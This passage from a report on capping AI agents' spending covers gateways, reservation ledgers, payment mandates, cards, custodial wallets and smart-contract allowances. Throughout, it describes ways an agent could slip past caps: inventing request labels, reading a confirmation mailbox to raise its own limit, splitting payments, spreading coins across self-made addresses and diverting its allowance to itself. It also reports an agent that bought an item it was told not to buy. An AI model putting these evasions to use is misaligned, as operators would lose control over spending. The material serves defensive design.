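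Khan recommends using both levels, with a separate limit for each agent inside the provider's overall limit. That way, if the gateway fails, the operator loses at most the provider's limit plus any overshoot.

### Who holds the credentials and who can change the limit

Agents can bypass a gateway if they have credentials that work without it. The operator should keep the model provider's access key in the gateway and give each agent a separate key that works only there. The agents' machines also shouldn't contain saved sign-ins to billing accounts, because agents could use them as readily as they used one in the rebuilt Australian portal incident.

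The gateway also needs a reliable way to tell agents apart. Cloudflare lets a customer attach a label such as "agent_id" to each request and give every distinct label its own budget. But Cloudflare says the gateway accepts whatever label the application sends, so an agent that writes its own label could presumably get a fresh budget by inventing a new one for each request. To address this, Cloudflare introduced a closed beta in June 2026 that gives each agent a sign-in the gateway can verify. The customer can also set a single budget that covers all requests, whatever their labels. The gateway blocks a request if any budget that applies to it has been exceeded, so inventing labels wouldn't get around the shared budget.

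Permission to see a limit should be separate from permission to change it. An agent may plan better if it can see its remaining budget, but it doesn't need to edit the cap. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a gateway that companies run themselves, with read-only keys and keys that can also make changes. The gateway logs every change with the old and new values and the key or person responsible. Anthropic's *Claude Enterprise Admin API reference guide* describes the same separation, and only the account's primary owner can create the keys. Operators who use such a system should make sure no agent can read a file containing a key that can change limits.

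Whoever sets the limit also has to know what it covers. In Anthropic's gateway, an organisation-wide cap of $500 a month applies to each developer separately, so 40 developers can spend a total of $20,000 a month.

US stock-market rules also address who controls a limit. Some stockbrokers used to let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker checking them first. The Securities and Exchange Commission banned this in 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Brokers must have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can write its own trading software but can't control the broker's limits on it. The operator of an AI agent is like the broker, and the agent is like the customer.

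### Why the cost has to be set aside first

A check in the right place can still fail if several agents pass it at the same time, as in the delegation fan-out cases in Khan's catalogue. Khan tested this with three helpers sharing a budget of 60 thousandths of a cent. Each helper made one call that cost 23 thousandths, so the three calls together cost 69, which was 9 over the budget.

With an unguarded counter, all three helpers checked the budget before any of them had recorded a cost, and the group overspent in all 30 runs.

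Khan then tested three safer designs, and none overspent in any run:

- A *locked counter* in the programming language Python let only one helper at a time check the budget and set money aside. Each call had to reserve 31 thousandths, its estimated maximum cost. The first reservation left 29, so the program refused the other two helpers.
- A locked counter in another language, Rust, gave the same pattern of one call allowed and two refused. This test used a shorter prompt that cost almost nothing, so it is a weaker comparison.
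- A *split budget* gave each helper its own third. With a total of 60, each helper had 20, which was less than the required 31, so the program refused every call. With a total of 100, each had 33 and all three calls went through.

The split budget of 60 therefore prevented overspending by preventing all work, so an operator comparing designs should count completed tasks as well as overruns. The locked counter was also stricter than necessary. The first call cost 23 thousandths, which left 37, enough for a second reservation, but the program had already refused the other helpers instead of making them wait.

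Khan ran the experiment with the model's randomness turned off, so the 30 runs were nearly identical. They show that the fault is real but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. The fault also depends on the size of the budget, since three calls costing 69 in total can't exceed a budget of 100.

Khan mainly wanted to prevent the programming mistake. In the Rust version, the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to a helper. This protects against a careless programmer, but an agent that can make requests outside the program can still bypass the budget.

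Tools that check the cost only after a call have a similar weakness even with a single agent. Khan compared five existing set-ups on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly. Three limited the number of steps, and the other two counted dollars after each call. All five exceeded a two-cent budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's software, which reserves money before each call, never did.

### A ledger that accounts for every token

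Bounded Autonomy, the token-budget system by Chen, Lyu and colleagues, applies reservation to a whole task. Its gateway handles each request in four stages:

1. **Reservation:** The gateway works out the most tokens the request could use and sets them aside. It counts the input and adds the maximum permitted output.
2. **Dispatch:** The gateway records that it is about to send the request, then sends it. If it crashes before an answer arrives, the tokens remain reserved until it can establish what happened.
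3. **Settlement:** The gateway charges the actual use, even if the request failed, and returns the rest to the account it came from.
4. **Release:** The gateway checks the result and any effects on outside systems before it passes the result to the agent.

At every moment, the ledger must satisfy this equation:

total cap = settled + in flight + held by steps + unallocated + recovery pool

"Settled" means tokens already used, and "in flight" means tokens reserved for requests without a final charge. Steps hold the unused part of their budgets. The recovery pool is a separate reserve for interrupted steps.

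Suppose a total cap of 1,000,000 tokens consists of 420,000 that the gateway has settled, 30,000 it has in flight, 150,000 held by the agents' current steps, 300,000 unallocated and 100,000 in the recovery pool. An agent now makes a request with 6,000 tokens of input and up to 10,000 tokens of output, but the answer needs only 1,500.

| Account | Before the request | After reservation | After settlement |
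|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Settled | 420,000 | 420,000 | 427,500 |
| In flight | 30,000 | 46,000 | 30,000 |
| Held by steps | 150,000 | 134,000 | 142,500 |
| Unallocated | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Recovery pool | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

No account can go below zero, so the settled amount can never exceed the total cap. The gateway makes each change to the ledger as a single operation, so two simultaneous requests can't reserve the same tokens, as they did with Khan's unguarded counter.

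The argument depends on no request using more than the gateway reserved for it. If the model provider reports that a request used more, the gateway blocks further requests and ends the task, but the provider has already supplied the excess tokens.

The ledger covers only tokens. A tool that uses no tokens could still run for hours or return an enormous file, so the gateway limits running time and output size separately. In the tests, each task was limited to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, and each tool call was limited to two minutes.

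### What the tests of Bounded Autonomy found

Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, telecom companies and banks. For comparison, they ran the same agents with the same task plans but without the token budgets, the enforcing gateway or the recovery system.

Without an attack, the system made little difference. Agents based on a Qwen model completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and token use rose by 0.2%. With a DeepSeek model, success rose from 83% to 86% and token use fell by 1.4%. That three-point rise is only about four tasks, so it could easily be chance.

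The researchers then simulated attacks that made agents waste tokens. These are the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the system | Tokens per task with it | Success without | Success with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A tool returns a huge block of repeated text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 points lower |
| Irrelevant text builds up in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
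| Tool calls fail with false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The system was far better at limiting token use from huge tool outputs than from false errors. The false errors hadn't raised token use much above the roughly 179,000 tokens used without an attack, so there was less to save. When irrelevant text built up, the system cut token use by 22.5%, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks by about 18 out of 127. An operator may still prefer that result if a runaway bill would be worse than unfinished tasks.

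The researchers tested only one part of the system separately, the recovery pool. Some of the savings may come from simpler measures, such as capping the size of a tool's output or removing old conversation between steps. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how much the ledger contributes by itself.

They also assume that nobody has compromised the service that runs the tasks, the databases used to check results or the gateway. The simulated attackers could feed misleading text to an agent but couldn't edit its budget or send requests around the gateway. The results are good evidence about confused or manipulated agents but no evidence about an agent that tries to break into the gateway, so an operator has to test that separately.

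### The price of reserving ahead

Reserving the maximum ties up more of the budget than the agents will use. Khan's default method estimates a request's tokens from the length of its text and adds a safety margin. It typically reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of 50 cents, it spends $500 but has to reserve up to $3,000. On a prepaid account, that money has to be available in advance, but if the provider bills afterwards, the reservation exists only in the company's own ledger.

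Large reservations can stop useful work. Khan ran 40 small tasks with a budget of five cents. The software completed 22 and blocked the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. Each completed task had cost about 0.18 cents, but the software had to reserve roughly one cent before starting another, slightly more than what was left. The remaining money would have paid for five more tasks at the actual price.

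A method that adjusts its estimates based on earlier requests reduced the typical reservation to about 2.1 times the actual cost without a noticeable delay. Exact token counting before each call reduced it to about 1.0 times, but took an average of 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. For an agent that makes 50 calls in a row, that adds 47 to 87 seconds. Exact counting seems reasonable for a few expensive requests, while the adaptive method suits a long series of cheap ones.

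### Alerts and hard limits

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers that sent orders to exchanges. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, so the server without the update started running that function. The function was originally designed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the share count to another part of the system in 2005 without retesting the function, which now sent orders endlessly. The server sent millions of orders to the market in response to 212 customer orders.

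Knight had the right to control its own orders, but its controls weren't in the path that the faulty orders took. Before trading began, its computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The firm had also set a $2 million limit on the account that received the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

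At an average loss of about $10 million a minute, responding to an alert within five minutes would still have meant losing about $50 million. AI agents usually spend far more slowly, so alerts are more useful for them, but only as an early warning before a hard limit.

OpenAI offers both. To block requests, the customer has to enter a monthly limit for the organisation or project and also turn on "Enforce a hard limit". Older advice about these settings can be misleading. In *Project limits not being respected*, a post on OpenAI's forum from before the current system, a customer reported exceeding a one-dollar test budget and receiving only a warning email. Another post, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an earlier explanation that monthly budgets didn't stop requests.

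Anthropic caps most customers' monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on their usage tier. Customers can choose a lower limit. Customers on individually arranged terms have no automatic monthly cap, so setting their own matters more.

Cloudflare's gateway records the cost of each request only after the request finishes, so several simultaneous requests can pass the same check, as Khan's three helpers did. If 200 requests costing $2 each are under way when spending reaches the cap, the bill can exceed the cap by up to $400. Cloudflare also estimates costs from token counts and list prices, and its limits cover only models whose prices it knows. API7, a gateway software company, warns that the request that crosses a limit can still finish, as can others sent in the next few seconds. These are still hard limits because they block later requests, but an operator has to leave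 room for the overshoot and any delay in metering.

In an example from Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, the system warns administrators when a user has spent $300 in a month, blocks that user at $400 and allows no more than 500 requests a minute. Without the rate limit, an agent could spend the remaining $100 before anyone reads the warning.

Operators also have to decide what happens if the enforcement layer stops working. Anthropic's self-hosted gateway looks up each user's spending in a database and waits up to two seconds for an answer. If none arrives, the gateway lets the request through by default (*fails open*) so that a database fault doesn't stop everyone's work. An agent that could overload the database would then have no cap. The customer can instead set the gateway to *fail closed*, which means it refuses requests until the database works again.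 This is safer for an agent with access to large sums. If an interruption would do more harm than some extra spending, the operator can let the gateway fail open and rely on the provider's hard limit.

### What should happen at the limit

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to stop the agent as soon as it reaches the limit, but this can leave work half done. A purchasing agent might have paid a supplier without recording the order, or a research agent might have rented servers that keep running after it stops.

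Another option is to let the agent continue with fewer resources, for example with a cheaper model. This suits work such as summarising documents, where a slightly worse answer does little harm. It is a poor response to a runaway loop, because the agent keeps looping, just at a lower cost.

A third option is to keep a small reserve for finishing safely. Bounded Autonomy puts 10% of the total cap in a recovery pool and allows at most three recovery attempts per task. Nothing refills the pool, because otherwise an attacker could cause interruptions to get more tokens for the agent. The gateway also keeps checking for loops during recovery.

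In the tests, the pool raised the success rate from 23% to 64% when tools returned huge outputs, from 21% to 58% when irrelevant text built up and from 31% to 55% when tools returned false errors. These are averages over all intensities of each attack. Recovery used less than 40% of the tokens set aside for it. The figures come from one model under attack, so they don't show how much a reserve would help with ordinary overruns.

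An operator can reserve money in the same way. With a hard limit of $2,000, it could stop ordinary spending at $1,900 and keep $100 for a short list of closing actions, such as saving work, cancelling unfinished orders and shutting down servers. The gateway should start this closing phase and block anything that isn't on the list. If the agent controlled when the phase began, it could treat the $100 as part of its normal budget.

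The agent's program also has to recognise when it has reached a spending limit. Many programs retry a refused request, which makes sense if the service is briefly busy, but a monthly limit may not reset for weeks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for spending limits and warns that retrying won't restore access. Anthropic's gateway adds an instruction not to retry. A program that retries anyway may keep a rented server busy for days with requests that can't succeed.

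Retrying an action outside the gateway can be more expensive. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent reaches its limit just after sending a $900 payment, before it receives confirmation. Under the rules of Bounded Autonomy, the system would first check a trusted record, such as the order database. It would retry only if that record showed that the first payment hadn't gone through, and would not pay again if it couldn't find out.

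## Capping money held with banks, card issuers and custodians

When a bank, card issuer or custodian holds an agent's money, it can enforce the cap because every payment must go through it. A *custodian* is a company that holds assets, often cryptocurrency, for a customer and can refuse to move them. The operator usually has to set the limits, because the defaults range from very strict to none.

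### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a common set of rules for purchases by agents. According to FARIGATE, which makes software for checking such purchases, the protocol has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards. The rules centre on *mandates*, signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay.

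Suppose an employee of the laboratory-supplies firm asks the purchasing agent to buy a set of pipettes for at most $200 from one of two suppliers. The agent drafts a mandate with these limits. A *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software rather than a language model, shows the draft to the employee, who signs it. The agent then finds a set for $180. The supplier signs a record of the items and the price, and the agent signs a narrower mandate for exactly that purchase.

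Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, several parties check a purchase before the money moves. The last check, by the card issuer, is a normal part of any card payment.

| Who can refuse | What they check |
|---|---|
| The employee | Whether the drafted limits match the request |
| The company that stores the card details, and sometimes the card network | Whether the price and supplier fit the signed limits |
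| The supplier | Whether the mandate matches the order it signed |
| The supplier's payment processor | Whether the payment details belong to this order |
| The card issuer | Whether the card is active and has enough funds and limit left |

If the firm pays in cryptocurrency through a custodian, the custodian's signing service enforces the cap instead of the card issuer. Each transfer needs a signature made with the sending address's *private key*, a secret number. Fireblocks, a custody company, keeps the key and signs an agent's payment only if it meets the operator's rules.

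AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and requires the other parties to do their checks in ordinary code. But it lets one company fill several or all of the roles, in which case a single fault could let a payment past several checks.

### Limits in a signed mandate

A mandate can restrict the amount, the recipients, the card, the dates and the number of payments. In one example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to pay a single shop up to $200 within an hour, and the agent pays $199. AP2 recommends the shortest workable expiry time but doesn't require one, so an operator could sign a mandate that never expires.

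A mandate for repeated payments can also set a total budget. If it allows twelve monthly payments but has a budget of $1,000, an agent that pays $100 a month has to stop after ten. The budget works only if whoever checks the mandate keeps a running total. If two companies each see half of the payments and don't share their totals, the agent could spend $2,000. Allowing only one card in the mandate reduces this risk.

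As another safeguard, AP2 forbids an agent to present a new user-signed mandate until the previous one has been rejected, to stop it from making several purchases with one permission. A faulty agent could ignore this rule, so the companies that check mandates should record which ones they have already accepted.

The specification is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. It states no unit for the budget, and the example is 1000.00. A program that reads 100,000 cents as 100,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount. Operators should test the limit with a payment slightly above it before they rely on it.

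### Cards for agents

The simplest card for an agent is a single-use card number, which stops working after one payment. The operator can give it a $200 limit and hand it to the agent for one order. Anyone who steals the number afterwards can't use it. A reusable card with a monthly limit suits regular purchases better. In either case, the cap works only if the agent can't issue cards, since twenty single-use cards with $200 limits would let it spend $4,000.

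Card networks are building more specific controls. Visa describes a scheme called Visa Intelligent Commerce, which gives the agent a substitute card number that only it can use. For each purchase, the agent requests payment details for a particular amount and merchant. Visa checks this request against the cardholder's approved instruction, then checks the merchant's charge against the request. If the agent requested $150 for a shoe shop and the shop tried to charge $170, the payment should fail. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, cardholders can also preset dollar limits, types of merchant and prompts for approval.

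Some refusals can happen before the agent starts shopping. Visa requires the company offering the agent to register it, and normally ties the cardholder's approval to a *passkey*, a sign-in key stored on their device. A request to link a card to a device can be approved, refused, or met with a demand for more proof of identity.

A card network can check an amount more easily than a description. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives the example of a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5, with good reviews, for at most $150. A $140 charge from a shoe shop is within the limit, but it doesn't show the shoes' size or reviews.

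These descriptions come from Visa, which says the product is still in development and may not be available everywhere. Visa (2026) announced a related service with spending controls in April, as a pilot with selected partners. Mastercard announced a comparable scheme, Agent Pay, in 2025. There seems to be no independent test of how reliably either network stops an agent that departs from its instructions.

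### What custodial wallets allow by default

Circle's default limit is 100 USDC a month, but Fireblocks' agent software has no default limit per payment or per period. Fireblocks tells customers to set these limits in its policy rules. By default, the software checks that the account holds enough money, but this only prevents payments that would fail anyway. If the account holds $5,000 and no rule restricts amounts, the agent can pay whatever a merchant charges, up to $5,000.

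Fireblocks advises customers to give each agent, or each team's group of agents, its own vault account. Fireblocks doesn't do this automatically. Separate accounts stop one compromised agent from spending another's money and let the operator withdraw one agent's access without affecting the rest.

The company also recommends keeping the balance small and topping it up on a schedule. The balance limits the agent's spending only until the next top-up, although the company calls it a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend.

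Circle's limits have several gaps that an operator should know about:

- They count only USDC and its euro counterpart, EURC, so other coins need a separate restriction.
- An agent may already have given an outside service permission to take coins from its wallet. If it approved 5,000 USDC last month, the service can still take them after the operator lowers the limit to 100.
- Circle confirms each change to a limit with a code sent to the email address that the agent's session uses. An agent that can read that mailbox may be able to raise its own cap.

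Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, which is safer than a code in a mailbox. Mistakes are expensive because nobody can reverse a completed transfer on a blockchain. (Agents that hold their own keys can bypass a custodian altogether.)

### Combining limits on payments, days and recipients

When several limits apply, a payment has to satisfy all of them. Suppose the purchasing agent may pay only suppliers A, B and C, and may spend up to $500 per payment, $800 a day with each supplier and $2,000 a day in total.

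| Requested payment | Result | Spent so far that day |
|---|---|---:|
| $450 to A | Allowed | $450 |
| $450 to A | Refused, because A would receive $900 | $450 |
| $600 to B | Refused, because it exceeds $500 | $450 |
| $400 to B | Allowed | $850 |
| $400 to B | Allowed | $1,250 |
| $500 to C | Allowed | $1,750 |
| $300 to C | Refused, because the total would be $2,050 | $1,750 |
| $100 to D | Refused, because D isn't on the list | $1,750 |

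The agent can still spend $250 that day with A or C, but nothing with B.

Without the cap on the daily total, the agent could spend $800 with each of the three suppliers, for a total of $2,400. Adding a fourth supplier would raise this to $3,200, even though nobody had changed the limit for any supplier. Dakota, a payments company, therefore won't let anyone add a recipient to an agent's list unless there is also an overall limit on the amount or the number of payments. Replacing one recipient with another counts as adding one, because the new recipient starts with an unused budget.

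### Why the balance differs from what the agent can spend

An account balance can be higher or lower than the amount the agent can still spend. Suppose the purchasing agent's account shows $1,200. A supplier has obtained authorisation for a $300 order but hasn't collected the money yet, and a $150 subscription is due on Friday. That leaves $750. If the account has a $1,000 overdraft, the agent can spend $1,750. But if the agent has only $500 left under its daily cap, it can spend no more than $500 today.

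*Unsettled authorisations* cause trouble because the final charge can differ from the authorised amount, for example when a hotel adds a meal to the bill. Payments in coins can also settle some time after they are authorised. A Fireblocks agent signs a payment, and the merchant's payment service carries it out later. An agent with $100 in its account might therefore sign three $80 payments before the first one settles. Only one can go through, unless a scheduled top-up arrives while the others are still valid. The operator should subtract each payment from the balance as soon as the agent signs it.

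A subscription commits money before it leaves the account. Dakota deducts scheduled payments from the agent's remaining budget before they go out, and counts each one against the budget for the period when it is due. This prevents the agent from spending the same money twice, but it doesn't cancel subscriptions the firm no longer wants.

If refunds restore an agent's budget, the agent can buy and return goods repeatedly, and a $2,000 cap no longer limits its total payments. If they don't, an agent that returns a faulty $900 instrument may be unable to buy a replacement. A reasonable compromise is to restore a cumulative budget, but not the daily cap, once the money has arrived. Store credit needs its own record because spending it doesn't show up in the bank's records.

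A limit on how much money an agent holds is nearly useless if the agent can buy on credit. An agent with no money may still be able to spend $10,000 with a credit card, so the operator has to cap its spending or its credit line instead.

### Whether a permitted payment served the task

Payment records can show that a purchase was within the agent's limits, but not that the firm needed it. For example, the purchasing agent could buy a $180 set of pipettes with valid signatures and within every limit, even though the storeroom already has twelve.

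Records sometimes don't show whether anyone authorised a purchase. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, yet none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted the order because the user had given the agent general access to the account weeks earlier.

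Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that appears in every company's records and points to a signed version of the user's limits. The retailer would check those limits before accepting the order. AP2 provides part of this, because its mandates can serve as evidence of what the user approved, but it doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how long companies must keep the records. It also can't correct a mandate that the agent drafted badly and the user signed without reading.

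US law may soon require some of these records. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It seems to have gone no further. The bill mainly concerns consumers' right to use agents of their choice on large online platforms, and it would require providers of such agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission.

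The June discussion draft, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), contains duties that bear on spending. An agent would have to follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and keep real-time records of its actions. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. However, an agent wouldn't have to hand over records that the user had told it to delete, so evidence could be missing in a later dispute.

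The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill doesn't divide losses among users, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent acts without authority. The bill also doesn't address when an agent's purchase legally binds the user. Until a law or a court settles these questions, an operator should assume that it may have to bear the loss and set its caps accordingly.

### Separating approval from release

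Firms have long had to control their employees' spending. They typically give each manager an approval limit, such as $5,000 for a supervisor and $50,000 for a director. One person approves a payment and another sends it, so a single dishonest or careless employee can't both decide that the firm owes money and pay it. A third person may compare the bank statement with the approvals.

This division of work also suits agents. The agent can propose a payment, a person can approve it, and the bank or custodian can release it after checking that the amount and recipient match the approval. Similarly, Fireblocks lets customers require a person to approve, on a phone, any payment above a chosen amount, and the company signs only after that approval. The agent should have no credentials for approving payments or adding recipients.

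A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person who approves a payment. If both agents use the same model, they may share a fault, and the same misleading text on a supplier's website could fool both. In Anthropic's office shop, the agent acting as chief executive approved most requests for leniency. Employees may also lose their jobs for approving a bad payment, which gives them a reason to be careful that an agent may lack.

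Checking 400 payments a day at one minute each would take almost seven hours, and the approver would probably stop reading them. Requiring approval only for payments above $500 reduces the number, but an agent could split a $1,200 purchase into three payments of $400. Applying the threshold to each supplier's daily total prevents such splitting within a single day. The approver should also see the supplier's own order record, because the agent's summary may be wrong.

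Many firms also compare an invoice with the order and with a record of what arrived before they pay it. This control comes closest to showing whether a payment served its purpose, and it works just as well when an agent placed the order, provided that someone counts the delivered goods.

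## Cryptocurrency that agents control with their own keys

An agent that holds its own private key can send cryptocurrency without anyone's permission, so the operator has to build the cap into the way the agent holds its coins. A cryptocurrency network keeps a public record of how many coins each address has. To move coins, someone signs a transfer with the sending address's private key. The computers that run the network record the transfer if the signature is valid and the address has enough coins. They don't check who signed it, so the operator or a thief with a copy of the key can make the same payments as the agent.

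Creating a new address is free. A program picks a random number as the private key and calculates the address from it without contacting anyone, so nobody can refuse an agent a second address the way a bank can refuse it a second account. If an operator limits each address to $500, an agent with $50,000 can comply by dividing the money among 100 addresses.

### Who has to sign

How much the operator can enforce depends on whose signature a payment needs.

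| Who signs | What enforces the cap | How an agent could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian | The custodian's rules | By changing the rules or receiving money elsewhere |
| The agent and a person together | The person's refusal | By misleading the person |
| The agent, through a smart contract | The contract's code | Through a bug, or with coins held outside the contract |
| The agent alone | Nothing outside the agent's own system | By signing |

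A custodian can keep the key from an agent without slowing the agent's trading. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes Turnkey, a signing service that keeps the key in protected hardware and, like Fireblocks, can check each payment against preset rules before signing.

Shared signing usually works by splitting a key into shares. With three shares, any two holders can sign together without reassembling the key. The agent could hold one share and a manager another, with the third in the firm's safe. The agent then can't pay alone, and the firm can still move the coins if the agent's share is lost.

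*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a design in which several servers each run a copy of the agent and hold one share of its key. This protects the coins if someone breaks into one server. It doesn't cap the agent's spending, because copies that make the same mistake will all sign the same bad payment.

### A daily allowance, step by step

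A smart contract can hold coins at its own address and pay them out only under the rules in its code. Safe, a widely used contract wallet, has an allowance add-on that works roughly this way. The laboratory-supplies firm could use such an add-on to limit its purchasing agent to spending 100 USDC a day.

1. The firm creates the contract, registers its own key as the *owner key* and deposits 3,000 USDC.
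2. The agent's program generates an *agent key* and gives the firm the matching address. The agent never sees the owner key.
3. The firm uses the owner key to record the agent's address, the coin, the amount (100) and the period (24 hours).
4. The agent signs a request to pay a supplier 60 USDC. The contract checks the signature, pays, and records 60 as spent.
5. The agent requests another 50. That would bring the total to 110, so the contract refuses.
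6. At the first request after the 24 hours are over, the contract sets the amount spent back to zero. Unused allowance doesn't carry over.
7. To cut the agent off, the firm uses the owner key to delete the allowance.

For coins inside the contract, this spending limit nearly meets Anderson's three conditions for a reference monitor. Every payment has to pass through the code, only the owner key can change the limit, and the code is short enough to check thoroughly. The contract also tracks spending by key, so fifty copies of the agent that share one key share one allowance.

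The allowance has some weaknesses. It uses a fixed window, so the agent can spend 200 USDC within a few minutes around the reset. Revocation takes effect only when the network records it, and until then the agent can spend whatever is left of its allowance. The limit is also set in coins instead of dollars, which hardly matters for USDC but matters a lot for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. If ether doubles in price, an allowance of 0.05 ether buys twice as much.

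Some contract wallets offer *session keys*, which expire and work only for listed actions. For example, a key might allow trading on one exchange for six hours. Session keys suit agents that need to do more than make payments. But an agent with permission to trade can lose money without sending any to a stranger, for instance by swapping 1,000 USDC for a worthless coin. A session key for trading therefore needs a limit on the amount traded.

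The blockchain TON has a simpler design. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a separate wallet for the agent, to which the user holds an owner key and the agent holds an operator key. The user can withdraw the money, replace the agent's key or deactivate the agent at any time. The agent has complete control of whatever is in the wallet, and the documentation describes no daily limit. It warns that a faulty agent can spend the entire balance before the user reacts, and advises users to deposit only what they can afford to lose.

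With this design, the deposit is the cap, so small top-ups are safer than one large deposit, as with a custodian. Customers' payments into the wallet would raise the balance, but the firm could withdraw the excess with its owner key. TON calls the contracts a developer preview, and nobody has audited them yet, so they aren't ready for large sums.

### Coins outside the contract

A contract's limits apply only to the coins inside it. Suppose the firm's agent sells market summaries for $300 a day and asks customers to pay an address that it generated itself. After 90 days the address holds $27,000. The contract's records don't include this money, and they show that the agent never spent more than 100 USDC a day.

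The agent could also save up its allowance. Safe's add-on lets the agent choose the recipient, so it can send 100 USDC a day to its own address and have 9,000 USDC there after 90 days. The contract records these transfers as ordinary spending.

A list of approved recipients prevents the second problem, provided that no approved supplier passes the money on. To prevent the first, the firm has to control what customers see. It can have ordinary software write the invoices and insert the firm's address, so that the agent never tells anyone where to pay. This doesn't help if the agent finds its own customers through another channel.

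The operator can look for an agent's income on most blockchains because they are public. Anyone who knows one of the agent's addresses can see every payment to and from it. However, an address that has never dealt with a known one looks like any stranger's. A cap enforced by a contract therefore depends on metering the agent's messages and network traffic as well as its wallet.

### Keys that no person can read

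Some developers have deliberately built agents whose keys nobody else can use. An early example is TEE_HEE, a chatbot launched in 2024 by people from the AI company Nous Research and from Teleport and Flashbots, which work on blockchain technology. It posted on the social network X every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether.

TEE_HEE's makers wanted to prove that no human was controlling the agent. The creators of earlier agents such as Truth Terminal had the same passwords and keys as their agents, so outsiders couldn't tell who was making the decisions. TEE_HEE's program ran inside protected hardware, generated its private key there and never sent the key out.

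Giving the program sole control of the X account was harder, because a person had to open it. The makers gave the program the passwords for the account and for an email address with no recovery options. The program changed both passwords, removed any phone number and connected apps, and ended all other sessions. The hardware then signed a statement linking the account's name to the program's published code, so anyone could check the claim of sole control.

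TEE_HEE was still far from independent. After seven days, it released the account passwords to its makers, who could also unplug the one machine it ran on at any time. TEE_HEE sent its questions to a language model through OpenRouter, a commercial service, and Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Anyone who could alter the model's answers could have influenced what TEE_HEE did with its key.

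An agent whose key is kept in protected hardware can still be capped. An ordinary program around the language model holds the key and signs transactions. If the developer writes a limit of 100 USDC a day into that program before launch, and the agent can't change the code, the hardware protects the limit along with the key. But the developer has to get the number right the first time or build in a way to change it, and whoever controls that mechanism controls the cap.

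### The successors, and who pays for their servers

Later projects have concentrated on agents that pay their own costs. Reliable figures for how much they hold are scarce.

Spore.fun, which also started in 2024, runs agents in protected hardware. The agents have their own wallets and issue coins to raise money. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent could create two successors, or "children", once its *fully diluted valuation* reached 500,000, presumably in dollars. This valuation is the latest price of the agent's coin multiplied by the total number of coins, so it is a poor measure of what the agent has. If there are a billion coins and the last one sold for $0.0005, the valuation is $500,000, even if the agent's wallet contains $200. People who own the parent's coins vote on what the children will be like.

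If the hardware works as intended, only a Spore agent can sign with its own key. People still vote on the agents' successors, buy the coins that fund them and run the machines. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, published the claim that the agents had broken free from human control over their money, which goes further than what has been demonstrated.

Two other projects are more open about who pays. Blockchain.News' *EigenCloud Launches AgentKit Beta for Autonomous AI Agents With Crypto Wallets* describes Sovra, an AI cartoonist built by EigenCloud. Sovra auctions its drawings and pays for its computing within limits its developer sets. Autonomys, which provides storage for AI agents, describes a Funding Agent that tops up its own computing credits when they run low. Users contribute the money, so the agent doesn't earn what it spends. Both descriptions rest on the companies' own accounts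 of their products.

The largest known sums belong to agents that aren't clearly independent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions that Truth Terminal promoted a coin in its wallet until the holding was worth over $1 million, but its creators had access to the keys. The paper also reports that an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 and accidentally sent coins worth $450,000, and that another, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether. Each agent must have had access to at least the amount it sent, but the transfers don't show that either agent alone held its keys. A contract with a limit of $1,000 per payment would have blocked either transfer if it went out as a single payment.

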